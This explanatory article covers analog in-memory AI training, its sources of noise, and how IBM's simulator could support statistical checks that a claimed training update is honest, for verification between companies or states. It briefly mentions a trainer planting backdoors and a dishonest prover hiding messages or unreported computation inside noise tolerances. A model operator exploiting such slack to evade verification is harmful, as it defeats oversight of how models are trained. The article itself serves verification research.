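# Checking analog AI training against a calibrated noise simulator

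## How analog chips train, and why a run cannot be repeated exactly

An analog AI chip stores a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as electrical conductances in an array of memory cells, and multiplies by passing current through them. Nearly all large models train instead on digital chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), which store each weight as bits, fetch it from memory for every calculation and write it back afterwards. Moving those bits takes much of the time and energy of training. An analog array avoids this movement because it calculates where the weights are stored. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2024), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, cite a projected energy efficiency 40 to 140 times that of an NVIDIA A100 GPU.

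Analog chips cannot repeat a training run exactly because their conductances fluctuate. A chip that performs the same training step twice ends with two slightly different sets of weights. Designers can accept this because training tolerates a good deal of noise. It is a harder problem for an outsider who wants to check that a company or a government trained a model the way it claims, because the most direct check is to repeat part of the run and see whether the results match.

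### Weights as conductances

The basic structure is the crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at every crossing. To multiply a vector by a matrix, the chip applies one voltage to each row. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the cell's conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law, the currents that meet on a column wire add up. If a column has two cells with conductances of 3 and 5 microsiemens, and the rows carry 0.1 and 0.2 volts, the current at the bottom of the column is 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 microamperes, which is one entry of the product. All the columns produce their sums at the same time, so multiplication time hardly depends on the size of the array.

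Conductance is never negative but weights often are, so most designs store each weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. Converters at the edges of the array turn digital inputs into voltages and column currents into digital numbers. In phase-change memory cells, the conductance depends on how much of the material is crystalline. In resistive memory, it depends on a thin conducting filament that grows or dissolves inside an insulator. In electrochemical memory, it depends on ions that a voltage drives into a channel.

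### One training step

Backpropagation, the standard training method, repeats three operations. In the forward pass, the chip applies each layer's inputs to the rows, reads the columns and passes the result to the next layer, keeping a copy of the inputs. In the backward pass, it sends the output error back through the same cells by applying voltages to the columns and reading the rows, which multiplies the error by the transposed matrix. The third operation, the update, changes the weights. The weight that connects input *i* to output *j* should change by η·x<sub>i</sub>·δ<sub>j</sub>, where x<sub>i</sub> is the input, δ<sub>j</sub> is the error and η is a small constant called the learning rate.

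A crossbar can make this change in place. *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) introduced the scheme that much later work builds on. Each row sends a random train of short voltage pulses, with the probability of a pulse in each time slot proportional to x<sub>i</sub>, and each column does the same for δ<sub>j</sub>. A single pulse carries half the voltage a cell needs to switch. When a row pulse and a column pulse coincide, the cell receives the full voltage and its conductance moves by one small step. The expected number of coincidences is proportional to x<sub>i</sub>·δ<sub>j</sub>, so the array does every multiplication by counting coincidences, in all its cells at the same time.

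Suppose a row sends a pulse with probability 0.8 in each slot and a column with probability 0.5. Their pulses coincide with probability 0.4 in each slot. A train of ten slots then gives four steps on average, and if each step is worth 0.001, the weight moves by 0.004 on average. (Most of Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations use ten slots and steps of 0.001.) But the count varies between trains, with a standard deviation of about one and a half steps, and is exactly four only a quarter of the time. In Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations on handwritten digits, networks trained this way still ended with error rates indistinguishable from those of ordinary training.

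This first layer of randomness need not prevent a check. The prover, the party that ran the training and makes a claim about it, can record the pulse trains or the seed of the generator that produced them. The verifier, the party that checks the claim, then knows that a given cell received four effective pulses, but not what those pulses did to the cell.

Other designs count the pulses digitally, outside the array. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that runs the forward and backward passes on analog cells but computes the gradient, the desired change in each weight, digitally. A digital buffer adds up these changes, and the controller sends a whole number of pulses once the total exceeds one step. A verifier with the logged inputs and errors could recompute that number exactly. The pulses are "open-loop", meaning nobody measures the cell's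 new value afterwards.

### The sources of scatter

Repeated pulses change the same cell by different amounts, which is called cycle-to-cycle variation. *Unsupervised Learning on Resistive Memory Array Based Spiking Neural Networks* attributes this, in filament-based cells, to the random way oxygen vacancies form and vanish when a voltage is applied. Device-to-device variation is the lasting difference between cells meant to be identical. For example, one cell may take larger steps than its neighbour, or receive less of the voltage because it sits at the far end of a wire. Engineers can in principle measure these lasting differences cell by cell, but they cannot measure a cycle-to-cycle fluctuation in advance.

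Reading also adds error, because the current through a cell fluctuates even when the cell's state doesn't change, and the amplifiers at the foot of each column add more. Conductances also drift over hours and months. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, programmed 3,456 resistive cells to values between 16 and 100 microsiemens and found that 90.7% of them had moved by less than 3 microsiemens after 90 days. They consider this high stability, and it is by the standards of the field, but about one cell in eleven still moved by at least 3 microsiemens.

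A converter always rounds the same current to the same number, but noise can change which number a reading rounds to. In the typical settings that Le Gallo and colleagues list for IBM's simulator, the output converter has 254 steps over a range from −10 to 10, or 0.079 per step, and the output noise is 0.04, about half a step. These settings imply that two readings of the same column would return different digital values roughly half the time. An array with 512 columns would practically never give the same output vector twice, even with its weights unchanged.

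*Continuous Kinetic Model of Counterion-Mediated Redox Switching in 14-Bit Molecular Memristors* (2026) reports, for one experimental type of cell, a cycle-to-cycle variation of 31.9 nanosiemens per write step, or 8.9%. If the percentage refers to the average step, that step is about 358 nanosiemens, and an update of four pulses should raise the conductance by about 1,430 nanosiemens. Independent errors add as squares, so the scatter from four pulses is 31.9 × √4, or about 64 nanosiemens. Measuring the change requires reading the cell before and after, which adds read noise. The reported read noise ranges from 27.2 to 80.5 nanosiemens depending on the conductance. At a mid-range value of 50 nanosiemens, the two readings together contribute 50 × √2, or about 71 nanosiemens. Combined the same way, the write and read errors total about 95 nanosiemens, or 7% of the intended change.

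| Contribution to one four-pulse update | Standard deviation (nS) |
|---|---|
| Cycle-to-cycle variation, four pulses | 64 |
| Read noise, two readings at 50 nS each | 71 |
| Both together | 95 |
| Difference between two honest runs | 135 |

The same work gives a device-to-device mismatch of 107.2 nanosiemens, which the table leaves out. Subtracting the first reading from the second would cancel a constant offset, but a cell that takes oversized steps would show the excess in every update. A noise model, which describes mathematically how a chip's results scatter around their ideal values, should therefore treat the two cases differently.

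Each of these errors affects one cell in one step, but over a whole run they can visibly change the outcome. When Renaudineau and colleagues trained a small single-layer classifier on their chip five times, its final accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.7%.

### Why repeat a training run

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh give a commercial reason for checking training in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They imagine an education start-up that pays a larger company to adapt a language model to the start-up's data. The company could add data that spreads misinformation, plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger) or save money by training less than it promised. The start-up receives a file of weights and has no easy way to tell whether the company did any of this.

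Verification between states involves higher stakes and less trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that governments may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can confirm that rivals do the same. One task they set out is to verify that the prover produced its declared models in the way it claims, and one option they offer is to re-run part of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

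Re-execution means repeating a claimed computation from the same starting point and comparing the results. The starting point is usually a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and any other training state at one moment of the run. A match is strong evidence that the claim is true, because a training step has millions of outputs, and somebody who used other data or fewer examples would not get the same bits by luck. A mismatch is equally informative, provided that honest parties always get the same results.

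Checking two runs for exact equality also takes little computation. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer stores short digital fingerprints (hashes) of its checkpoints in a tree, and an auditor who has repeated the training compares only the fingerprint at the top. If the two fingerprints differ, a binary search down the tree finds the first step where the runs differ, and a judge with little computing power can examine that step alone. This requires bit-for-bit agreement, because a hash changes completely when one bit of its input changes, so two honest analog runs would fail at the first comparison.

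### Rounding on a GPU

GPUs used to have a milder version of the same problem. A computer rounds after every addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different GPUs split large sums in different ways. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into vectors. Changing the number of inputs processed together shifted the outputs by about 10<sup>−7</sup> at 32-bit precision and 10<sup>−4</sup> at 16-bit precision, while repeated runs under fixed conditions gave identical outputs. Over many training steps, these tiny differences grow until two models give different answers.

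Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences between GPUs by computing at 64-bit precision and regularly rounding to 32 bits, which discards the digits where their results differ. This fails when a value lies almost midway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer therefore logs the rounding direction for values near a midpoint, and the auditor copies it. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced exactly the same weights, both for ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million.

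Two years later the position is stronger, at least for inference, the running of a finished model. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that a verifier can reproduce the results of ordinary inference software on NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit. The verifier needs to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was split among chips, and how many inputs were processed together. Separate cards of the same type gave identical results. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPUs' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on an attention block, a standard component of language models, it matched all 71 million intermediate values. The only true randomness Cankaya found came from atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to the same number in whatever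 order they finish.

Cankaya did not test training, which uses such operations more often, in the backward pass and when many chips combine their gradients. Deterministic replacements exist, and according to the same paper frontier developers already prefer them. Repeating a digital training run exactly therefore looks like an engineering task, though nobody in this literature has shown it across different hardware at the scale of a frontier model.

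Requiring exact matches also makes cheating harder. If a verifier must accept approximate matches, a dishonest prover can hide things inside the tolerance, such as secret messages in the last digits or unreported computation. With exact matching, a modest random sample is likely to detect even rare misreporting. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of catching a prover who misreports one record in a thousand.

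### Noise in a memory cell

Anyone who has the inputs and the order of operations can reproduce a rounding error. An analog fluctuation cannot be reproduced this way, because it depends on how the atoms in a cell are arranged when the pulse arrives, and that arrangement is not logged and cannot be restored. A fixed seed can replay a crossbar's pulse trains or a simulator's imitation of the noise, but the simulated noise will not match the noise that occurred on the chip.

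Using the same chip does not help much. To start from a checkpoint, the verifier has to write the saved weights back into the cells, which adds new errors, and the saved weights already contain read noise from when they were saved. The cells have also aged. Renaudineau and colleagues found that the same train of 0.9-volt pulses reduced conductance more after a device had gone through many cycles of use. Using a different chip of the same design adds device-to-device differences, whereas swapping one GPU for another of the same type leaves every bit of the result unchanged.

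A rounding log works for checking GPU training but not analog training. On a GPU, the verifier uses the log only to choose between two neighbouring numbers, and only when the verifier's own result lies close to the rounding boundary. On an analog chip, the prover would have to measure and record what each pulse did, so the log would contain the scatter of every cell, which is the difference between the claimed update and the ideal one. A verifier who copied this log would agree with any update the prover claimed.

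Write-and-verify programming can reduce the scatter in conductance but not eliminate it. The controller reads a cell after each pulse and applies more pulses until the conductance is close to its target, but reading errors and drift limit how close it can get. Verification also removes much of the reason for training on analog hardware. Renaudineau and colleagues report that their single-pulse updates use 460 times less energy than conventional program-and-verify writing. Wu and colleagues chose not to verify every write because of the time and energy required, and they rely on later training steps to absorb the errors.

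### How far the hardware has come

There are no large analog training runs to check yet. Wu and colleagues collected the published studies in which analog arrays held all of a network's main weights. The largest network trained on physical devices, from a 2018 study, had about 205,000 weights. The largest simulated one is their own language model, with 123.5 million weights, about 1,400 times fewer than GPT-3. In the physical experiments, conventional computers often schedule the pulses or calculate the gradients. Renaudineau and colleagues read and pulsed real devices in arrays of up to 8,064, but software did the multiplications using the measured conductances.

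Wu and colleagues ran their main scaling experiments with a single random seed. These include the largest analog training run on record, which was simulated, so the results don't show how much two such runs would differ. They also note that the device model in a simulation may not match a particular chip. This mismatch matters more to a verifier than to the designer of a training method, because the verifier relies on the device model to judge honesty.

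Companies are also developing related analog chips. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that TetraMem has completed the design of a processor that stores up to 64 million weights in resistive memory, for audio, vision and small language models. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) describes the AX100 from the Chinese firm Anatrix, which solves matrix equations by letting a circuit settle into equilibrium. The chip assists training this way instead of by pulsing weights in a crossbar, and in the company's tests on two models it cut the computation needed for parameter updates by 92% and 56%.

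### From equality to plausibility

If honest runs never agree exactly, the verifier can settle for checking whether this step, on this kind of chip, could reasonably have produced the claimed update. The verifier would take the checkpoint, the training data and the logged pulses, and simulate the step many times with a noise model of the chip. The simulated updates scatter around the ideal result. A claimed update within their usual range passes, and one far outside it counts as evidence against the claim. Tools such as the IBM toolkit that Le Gallo and colleagues describe can run these simulations, and the IBM toolkit includes models fitted to measurements of real devices. Its makers wrote it to predict how accurate a network will be, and no published protocol appears to use it, or any similar simulator, to check a claim about analog training.

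Such a test is weaker than exact re-execution because a prover can hide any change small enough to pass for noise. If the noise model overestimates the chip's scatter, larger changes can go undetected, and if it underestimates the scatter, honest provers fail.

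## What the noise simulator computes

A verifier could use IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit to simulate a training step pulse by pulse. The kit is a free Python library that extends PyTorch, a standard framework for building neural networks. The user writes an ordinary network and chooses which layers would run on analog hardware. The kit replaces each of these layers with one or more tiles, each a simulated crossbar with its converters. The rest of the network runs in normal digital arithmetic.

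### The noisy multiplication

For the forward pass through one tile, Le Gallo and colleagues give the following formula, written here with *i* for inputs and *j* for outputs:

y<sub>j</sub> = α<sub>j</sub> · f<sub>adc</sub>( Σ<sub>i</sub> (w<sub>ij</sub> + σ<sub>w</sub>ξ<sub>ij</sub>) · (f<sub>dac</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + σ<sub>inp</sub>ξ<sub>i</sub>) + σ<sub>out</sub>ξ<sub>j</sub> ) + β<sub>j</sub>

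| Symbol | Meaning | Typical setting |
|---|---|---|
| x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub> | Digital input and digital output | |
| w<sub>ij</sub> | Weight stored in the cell | At most 1 in size |
| f<sub>dac</sub> | Converter from digital inputs to voltages | 254 steps from −1 to 1 |
| f<sub>adc</sub> | Converter from column currents to digital outputs | 254 steps from −10 to 10 |
| σ<sub>inp</sub> | Input noise | 0 |
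| σ<sub>w</sub> | Weight noise, a brief fluctuation of each cell during reading | 0.01 |
| σ<sub>out</sub> | Output noise from the amplifiers and other circuits | 0.04 |
| α<sub>j</sub>, β<sub>j</sub> | Digital scale and offset applied to the result | Set per layer or column |

Each ξ is a separate draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the kit makes new draws for every multiplication. The settings are in units where the largest weight and the largest input are both 1. An output noise of 0.04 is therefore 4% of the current that a single input of 1 sends through a single weight of 1.

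Both converters round to the nearest step and cut off anything outside their range:

f(z) = clip(q · round(z/q), −b, b), with q = 2b/254

Here b is the limit of the range and q is the step size, which is about 0.0079 for the input converter and 0.079 for the output converter.

For example, a column with two active inputs, 0.8 and 0.3, and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 has an exact output of 0.34. The input converter changes the inputs to 0.803 and 0.299, which makes the column total 0.342. Weight noise and output noise together have a standard deviation of 0.041. The output converter has no level between 0.315 and 0.394, so it cannot return 0.342. It returns 0.315 about 57% of the time, 0.394 about 37% and 0.236 about 5%.

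Output noise dominates in this example because only two cells contribute, but weight noise grows with the number of active inputs. If all 512 inputs of a large tile have a typical size of 0.4, weight noise adds 0.01 × 0.4 × √512, or 0.09, which is more than twice the output noise.

Some settings change the noise indirectly. By default, the kit divides the inputs by the largest input before conversion, so that they fill the converter's range, then multiplies the result by the same value. If an output still hits the limit, the kit can halve the inputs, repeat the multiplication and double the result, which also doubles the output noise. It can also model the voltage lost along the wires, using a quadratic approximation for each column. A verifier would have to copy all these choices from the chip's design.

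The backward pass uses the same formula with rows and columns swapped, and the user can give it different noise settings. If the prover has logged a layer's digital inputs and errors, the verifier can take them as given and simulate only the update. Without that log, the verifier also has to simulate the forward and backward passes, because their noise affects the gradient.

### From pulses to a weight change

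The kit uses Gokmen and Vlasov's pulse scheme, in which a weight changes whenever a row pulse and a column pulse coincide. By default, each pulse train has up to 31 slots. A cell cannot receive more pulses than the train has slots, so the kit caps very large updates.

*A flexible and fast PyTorch toolkit for simulating training and inference* (Rasch, Moreda and colleagues, 2021) describes a toolkit that draws the pulse trains and then applies the coincidences one after another. Applying them in sequence matters because, in many devices, the effect of a pulse depends on the weight's value after the previous pulse.

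Every simulated cell has its own step size. IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.simulator.configs.devices* defines it as

Δ<sub>ij</sub> = Δ<sub>min</sub> · (1 + d·a<sub>ij</sub> + σ<sub>dev</sub>ξ<sub>ij</sub>)

where Δ<sub>min</sub> is the average step over all cells, σ<sub>dev</sub> is the device-to-device variation and d is +1 for a pulse that raises the weight and −1 for one that lowers it. The term a<sub>ij</sub> makes upward steps larger or smaller than downward steps. The kit draws these values once, when it creates the simulated chip, and keeps them for the whole run. Cycle-to-cycle variation enters separately, with a new draw for each pulse.

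In the simplest device model, called constant step, a pulse has the same average effect wherever the weight is:

w ← w + d · Δ<sub>ij</sub> · (1 + σ<sub>cyc</sub>ξ)

The kit then clips the weight to the cell's own lower and upper bounds, b<sub>min</sub> and b<sub>max</sub>. (IBM's documentation writes this formula with a minus sign because it defines the direction by the signs of the input and the error.)

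Real cells often respond less and less as they approach the end of their range. The soft-bounds model describes this by shrinking the average step to zero at the bound:

up: w ← w + Δ<sub>ij</sub> · (1 − w/b<sub>max</sub> + σ<sub>cyc</sub>ξ)

down: w ← w − Δ<sub>ij</sub> · (1 − w/b<sub>min</sub> + σ<sub>cyc</sub>ξ)

In this version the noise is additive, so it stays the same size when the average step shrinks. The kit also offers multiplicative noise, where the upward step is Δ<sub>ij</sub>(1 − w/b<sub>max</sub>)(1 + σ<sub>cyc</sub>ξ) and the noise shrinks with the average step. At a weight of 0.9 and an upper bound of 1, additive noise is ten times as large as multiplicative noise. For the soft-bounds model behind the kit's resistive-array presets, IBM's documentation gives the multiplicative formula, but the default setting selects additive noise. A verifier who copied the documented formula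 would expect far too little scatter near the bounds.

Some device models add another layer, which IBM calls write noise. The kit keeps a hidden weight, which the pulses change, and an apparent weight, which the forward pass uses:

w<sub>apparent</sub> = w + σ<sub>write</sub> · Δ<sub>min</sub> · ξ

The kit draws a new ξ each time a pulse reaches the cell. A checkpoint read from such a chip contains the apparent weights, but the next update starts from the hidden ones, so the verifier doesn't know exactly where the update began.

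### One weight over four pulses

The table shows a cell with bounds of −1 and 1, a step of 0.12 in both directions and a cycle-to-cycle variation of 0.4158. The cell's weight starts at 0.400, and the cell receives three upward pulses and one downward pulse. Both models use the same random draws, and the noise in the soft-bounds column is additive.

| Pulse | Random draw ξ | Weight, constant step | Weight, soft bounds |
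|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Up | +0.5 | 0.545 | 0.497 |
| Up | −1.2 | 0.605 | 0.497 |
| Up | +0.8 | 0.765 | 0.598 |
| Down | −0.3 | 0.660 | 0.421 |

For the first pulse, the constant-step model gives a change of 0.12 × (1 + 0.4158 × 0.5) = 0.145. Under soft bounds, the change is 0.12 × (1 − 0.400 + 0.4158 × 0.5) = 0.097. The second pulse barely moves the soft-bounds weight because the random term almost cancels the average step. The downward pulse moves it by 0.177, more than any of the upward pulses, because the weight is far from its lower bound.

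The weights in the two models end 0.24 apart, about two full steps. Most of that gap comes from the device models rather than noise. With every random draw set to zero, the constant-step weight would end at 0.640 and the soft-bounds weight at 0.400, its starting value. A verifier who used the wrong device model could therefore reject an honest update even if the noise settings were correct.

The order of the pulses also affects the final weight. If the downward pulse came first, the noise-free soft-bounds weight would end at 0.477 instead of 0.400. One training example sends a cell pulses in only one direction, but different examples in a batch can push the cell in opposite directions. The prover's log should therefore record the order of the pulses. The kit has an option to count the upward and downward pulses on each cell, but a verifier could not repeat this calculation from the totals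 alone.

### Presets from measured devices

A preset is a ready-made set of parameters fitted to one measured type of device. The values below come from IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.simulator.presets.devices*.

| Preset | Average step | Weight range | Device-to-device variation of the step | Cycle-to-cycle variation | Write noise | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReRamArrayOM | 0.0949 | −1 to 1 | 0.7829 | 0.4158 | 1.4113 | Resistive memory array, "optimized material", published 2022 |
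| ReRamArrayHfO2 | 0.4622 | −1 to 1 | 0.7125 | 0.2174 | 0.5841 | Resistive memory array, baseline hafnium oxide, published 2022 |
| EcRam | 0.002 | −0.83 to 1.17 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | Lithium-based electrochemical memory, published 2018 |
| EcRamMO | 0.000282 | −0.83 to 1.17 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0 | Metal-oxide electrochemical memory, published 2019 |

The step and the range are in normalised weight units. The three noise columns are multiples of the step, so comparing them between presets requires converting them to weight units first. In those units, ReRamArrayOM has a cycle-to-cycle variation of 0.4158 × 0.0949, or 0.039, and a write noise of 0.134, which is larger than an average step.

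EcRamMO and EcRam have almost the same cycle-to-cycle noise in weight units, about 0.0006 per pulse, although the table lists a variation of 2.0 for EcRamMO and 0.3 for EcRam. EcRamMO has smaller steps, so it needs about 354 pulses to move a weight by 0.1 near the middle of its range, while EcRam needs 50. The total scatter over that move is about 0.011 for EcRamMO and 0.004 for EcRam. About 31% of individual EcRamMO pulses move the weight in the wrong direction.

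The two resistive arrays have few distinct levels, about 21 for ReRamArrayOM and four for ReRamArrayHfO2, calculated by dividing the range by the average step. Step size also varies widely between cells. If the steps of ReRamArrayOM followed a normal distribution with a relative spread of 0.7829, about one cell in ten would have a negative step. The preset instead uses a log-normal distribution, which is skewed and contains only positive values.

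Even a fitted preset leaves out some of what the researchers measured. About 13.5% of the cells in the "optimized material" array and about 10% in the hafnium-oxide array were faulty, but both presets set the proportion of faulty cells to zero by default. Someone studying a future chip may reasonably assume that manufacturers will fix such faults, but a verifier checking the array that IBM measured would have to change the setting to the measured proportion.

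The kit can also fit a device model to new measurements. In Le Gallo and colleagues' example, a resistive cell receives 200 upward pulses, 200 downward pulses and then 100 alternating pairs. The fitting tool extracts the step size, the bounds and other parameters from the response. Device-to-device variation can't be measured from one cell, so Le Gallo and colleagues assume it is 10%. The array measurements behind ReRamArrayOM gave 78%.

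The kit applies decay and random diffusion of the weights once per batch, and applies drift only when the user's program calls for it. The preset for capacitor-based cells includes some leakage, but IBM warns users to adjust it to the physical duration of a training step. A verifier would therefore need timestamps from the run as well as the pulses.

### Training algorithms and their extra state

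The calculation so far assumes in-memory gradient descent, where the pulses for each example go straight to the array that holds the weights. The array then carries only the hidden and apparent weights from one step to the next. This method is fast, but it trains poorly when the cells have few levels or unequal upward and downward steps. In an example by Le Gallo and colleagues, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits learned much less well with this method than with the alternatives below.

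Tiki-Taka uses two analog arrays. The pulses from each training example go to an auxiliary array, A, which accumulates the gradient. After a set number of updates, the chip reads A and sends pulses to the main array, W, in proportion to what it read. W may not change in a given step, and when it does, the change depends on many earlier examples, so a verifier who knows only W and the current batch cannot predict it.

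The second version, TTv2, puts a digital matrix, H, between the two arrays. The chip adds its readings of A to H, which averages out much of their noise before anything reaches W. Chopped-TTv2 also occasionally flips the sign of the incoming gradients, so a constant error in A's zero point cancels over time. AGAD, another successor, estimates that error during training and subtracts it.

Mixed-precision training is the method that Wu and colleagues use, with a digital gradient and a digital buffer. With H for the buffer, ΔW for the desired change and N for the number of pulses, each step follows this rule:

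N = trunc((H + ΔW) / (s·Δ<sub>min</sub>))

H ← H + ΔW − s·N·Δ<sub>min</sub>

Here s converts between the scale of the network's weights and the scale of the conductances, and trunc drops the fractional part. For example, with s = 1 and a step of 0.002, a buffer holding 0.0017 and a desired change of 0.0027 add up to 0.0044, so the cell receives two pulses and 0.0004 stays in the buffer. If the next desired change is 0.0012, the total is 0.0016, which is less than one step, so the cell receives no pulse.

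The buffer subtracts the nominal size of the pulses, regardless of how the cell responds to them. H is therefore as reproducible as N, and only the cell's response remains uncertain.

| Algorithm | Where the gradient accumulates | What a checkpoint needs besides W |
|---|---|---|
| In-memory gradient descent | Directly in W | Nothing further |
| Tiki-Taka | Analog array A | A |
| TTv2 | A, then digital matrix H | A and H |
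| Chopped-TTv2 | A, then H | A, H and the current signs |
| AGAD | A, then H | A, H and the estimated zero-point error |
| Mixed precision | Digital buffer H | H |

The digital entries in the last column are exact, but A, like W, is noisy to read, and its hidden state may differ from the reading. Tiki-Taka and its successors therefore give the verifier two uncertain arrays. Mixed precision is the easiest to check, but it loses part of the speed advantage of analog training. For a 512 × 512 tile, it needs about 262,000 digital multiplications per example to form the gradient, whereas the pulse scheme needs a number of digital operations proportional to 512.

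### Why the choice of simulator matters

Le Gallo and colleagues compare IBM's kit with four other open-source simulators, of which only NeuroSim and CrossSim still had active maintainers when the comparison appeared in January 2024. Both and IBM's kit can simulate training with digitally computed gradients, but only IBM's kit can simulate gradients computed inside the array. NeuroSim estimates a chip's speed and energy use, which the kit does not. IBM researchers were comparing their own product with its rivals, but how each program handles gradients is part of its design and easy to check.

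DNN+NeuroSim, a version of NeuroSim, adds up the gradients of a batch digitally, converts the total into a number of pulses and only then adds the variation between pulses. On a chip that updates in memory, every example sends its own pulses, and each pulse adds noise even if a later one cancels its effect. According to Rasch and colleagues, this difference leads DNN+NeuroSim to greatly underestimate the noise of in-memory updates.

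Suppose 100 examples each send one pulse to the same cell, 52 upward and 48 downward. The net change is four steps. A simulator that sums the updates before pulsing applies only four pulses, and with the cycle-to-cycle variation of ReRamArrayOM, their scatter is 0.4158 × √4, or 0.8 steps. The real chip applies all 100 pulses, so the scatter is 0.4158 × √100, or 4.2 steps. A verifier who assumed a scatter of 0.8 steps would reject many honest updates.

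Cancellation like this seems to be common. Wu and colleagues measured it in a small language model by dividing the total size of all contributions to a weight's gradient by the size of their sum. This ratio is 25 in the example above. Its average was well above 1 in all six types of weight matrix they examined, although a few weights with almost complete cancellation can raise such an average. The simulator has to follow the same sequence of operations as the chip, so the DNN+NeuroSim method is still reasonable for a mixed-precision chip, which adds up its gradients digitally.

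The choice of preset also matters, even within one simulator. In September 2026, Wu and colleagues trained the same small language models on Shakespeare's text under eight presets fitted to measured devices. All runs used mixed-precision training for 5,000 steps. The table gives the final validation loss for models with two and eight layers (transformer blocks). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on.

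| Device model | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Digital training, for comparison | 2.228 | 1.842 |
| EcRam | 2.314 | 1.864 |
| Capacitor | 2.331 | 1.870 |
| EcRamMO | 2.294 | 1.879 |
| ReRamArrayOM | 2.403 | 2.043 |
| ReRamES | 2.449 | 2.169 |
| ReRamSB | 2.478 | 2.249 |
| ReRamArrayHfO2 | 2.474 | 2.267 |
| Phase-change memory | 2.911 | 2.789 |

The comparison between ReRamES and ReRamSB is the most informative one for a verifier. IBM fitted both to the same published measurements of resistive memory, but ReRamES uses an exponential formula for the step, while ReRamSB uses a soft-bounds formula that IBM describes as a looser fit. ReRamSB's loss was 0.08 higher at eight layers, nearly four times the gap between EcRam and digital training. Each condition had only one random seed, so some of the difference could be chance, but ReRamSB had the higher loss at all four depths.

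Wu and colleagues caution that these results compare fitted models under one training procedure and do not rank the physical technologies. For example, of the two electrochemical presets, EcRam did slightly better than EcRamMO in the deeper models. But when the researchers changed how the simulated chip handled its inputs and outputs, EcRamMO did better at every depth.

### Estimating accuracy and certifying an update

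Rasch and colleagues describe the kit as a tool for developing algorithms and for functional verification, which here means finding out whether a network would work on analog hardware. Someone with that aim wants to know how accurate a trained network will be on a typical chip. A verifier has the narrower task of determining whether one particular chip could have turned these starting weights into those final weights.

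A noise model can be good enough to predict a network's accuracy but too inaccurate to check its training updates. When Le Gallo and colleagues changed the amount of device-to-device variation in a simulated resistive array, a small network tolerated about 120% of the measured level without a significant loss of accuracy. A simulator that overstated this variation by a fifth would still predict the network's accuracy well, but a verifier who relied on it would accept updates from too wide a range. Agreement between simulated and real accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the simulated updates have the right spread.

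The kit also simulates a random chip rather than the prover's. Each new simulation draws new cells from the preset's distribution unless the user fixes the seed, which only reproduces the same random chip. For a four-pulse update near the middle of the range under ReRamArrayOM, cycle-to-cycle variation contributes a standard deviation of about 21% of the intended change. Write noise in the weights before and after the update contributes another 50%, for a combined 54%. Not knowing the cell's own step size adds 78%, which raises the total to about 95%. With that much uncertainty, a single cell provides almost no evidence of whether the update was honest. A verifier would do better to measure the prover's cells and use those values in the model instead of the random ones.

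Each run of the kit produces one possible result and does not calculate how probable a claimed result is. The verifier has to calculate that probability separately, either from the formulas or from many runs.

The prover and the verifier have to agree on the software's version and settings. An early release of IBM's *aihwkit.simulator.configs.devices module* set the default range for the values of faulty cells to 1,000 and the default reset value to 0.01, while IBM's later code sets them to 0.1 and 0. These two settings make no difference in a run without faulty cells or resets. But a preset uses the defaults for any value it does not specify, so its name alone is not enough to identify the noise model.

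## What it means for an update to fall inside the simulated distribution

On an analog chip, one training step has many possible results, so a prover cannot claim that the step leads to one particular set of weights. The claim has to be about a probability distribution:

W<sub>1</sub> ~ P( · | w<sub>0</sub>, B, R, θ )

This means that the new weights are a random draw from a distribution that depends on four things:

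- w<sub>0</sub>, the starting checkpoint, with any extra state that the training algorithm carries
- B, the batch of training data
- R, the training rule, which includes the learning rate and the way the chip turns gradients into pulses
- θ, the device parameters, such as each cell's step size, bounds and noise

The verifier receives one set of weights, w<sub>1</sub>. The null hypothesis is that w<sub>1</sub> came from this distribution. The verifier then chooses an acceptance region A, the set of results that will count as honest, so that

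P( W<sub>1</sub> ∈ A | w<sub>0</sub>, B, R, θ ) = 1 − α

where α is the false-alarm rate. With α at 1%, one honest update in a hundred fails. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, set up a check on the outputs of language models in the same way. Their null hypothesis is that the provider followed an agreed specification and that any remaining differences are harmless numerical noise. The alternative is that the provider deviated in some way, which covers everything from a wrong setting to a different model.

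Unlike a mismatch in exact re-execution, a failed statistical check only makes the claim improbable, because normally distributed noise could in principle produce almost any set of weights. The false-alarm rate also doesn't determine which results the verifier should accept. Rejecting a random 1% of all possible results would give a 1% false-alarm rate but catch only about 1% of dishonest updates. A useful check rejects the results that a false claim would tend to produce.

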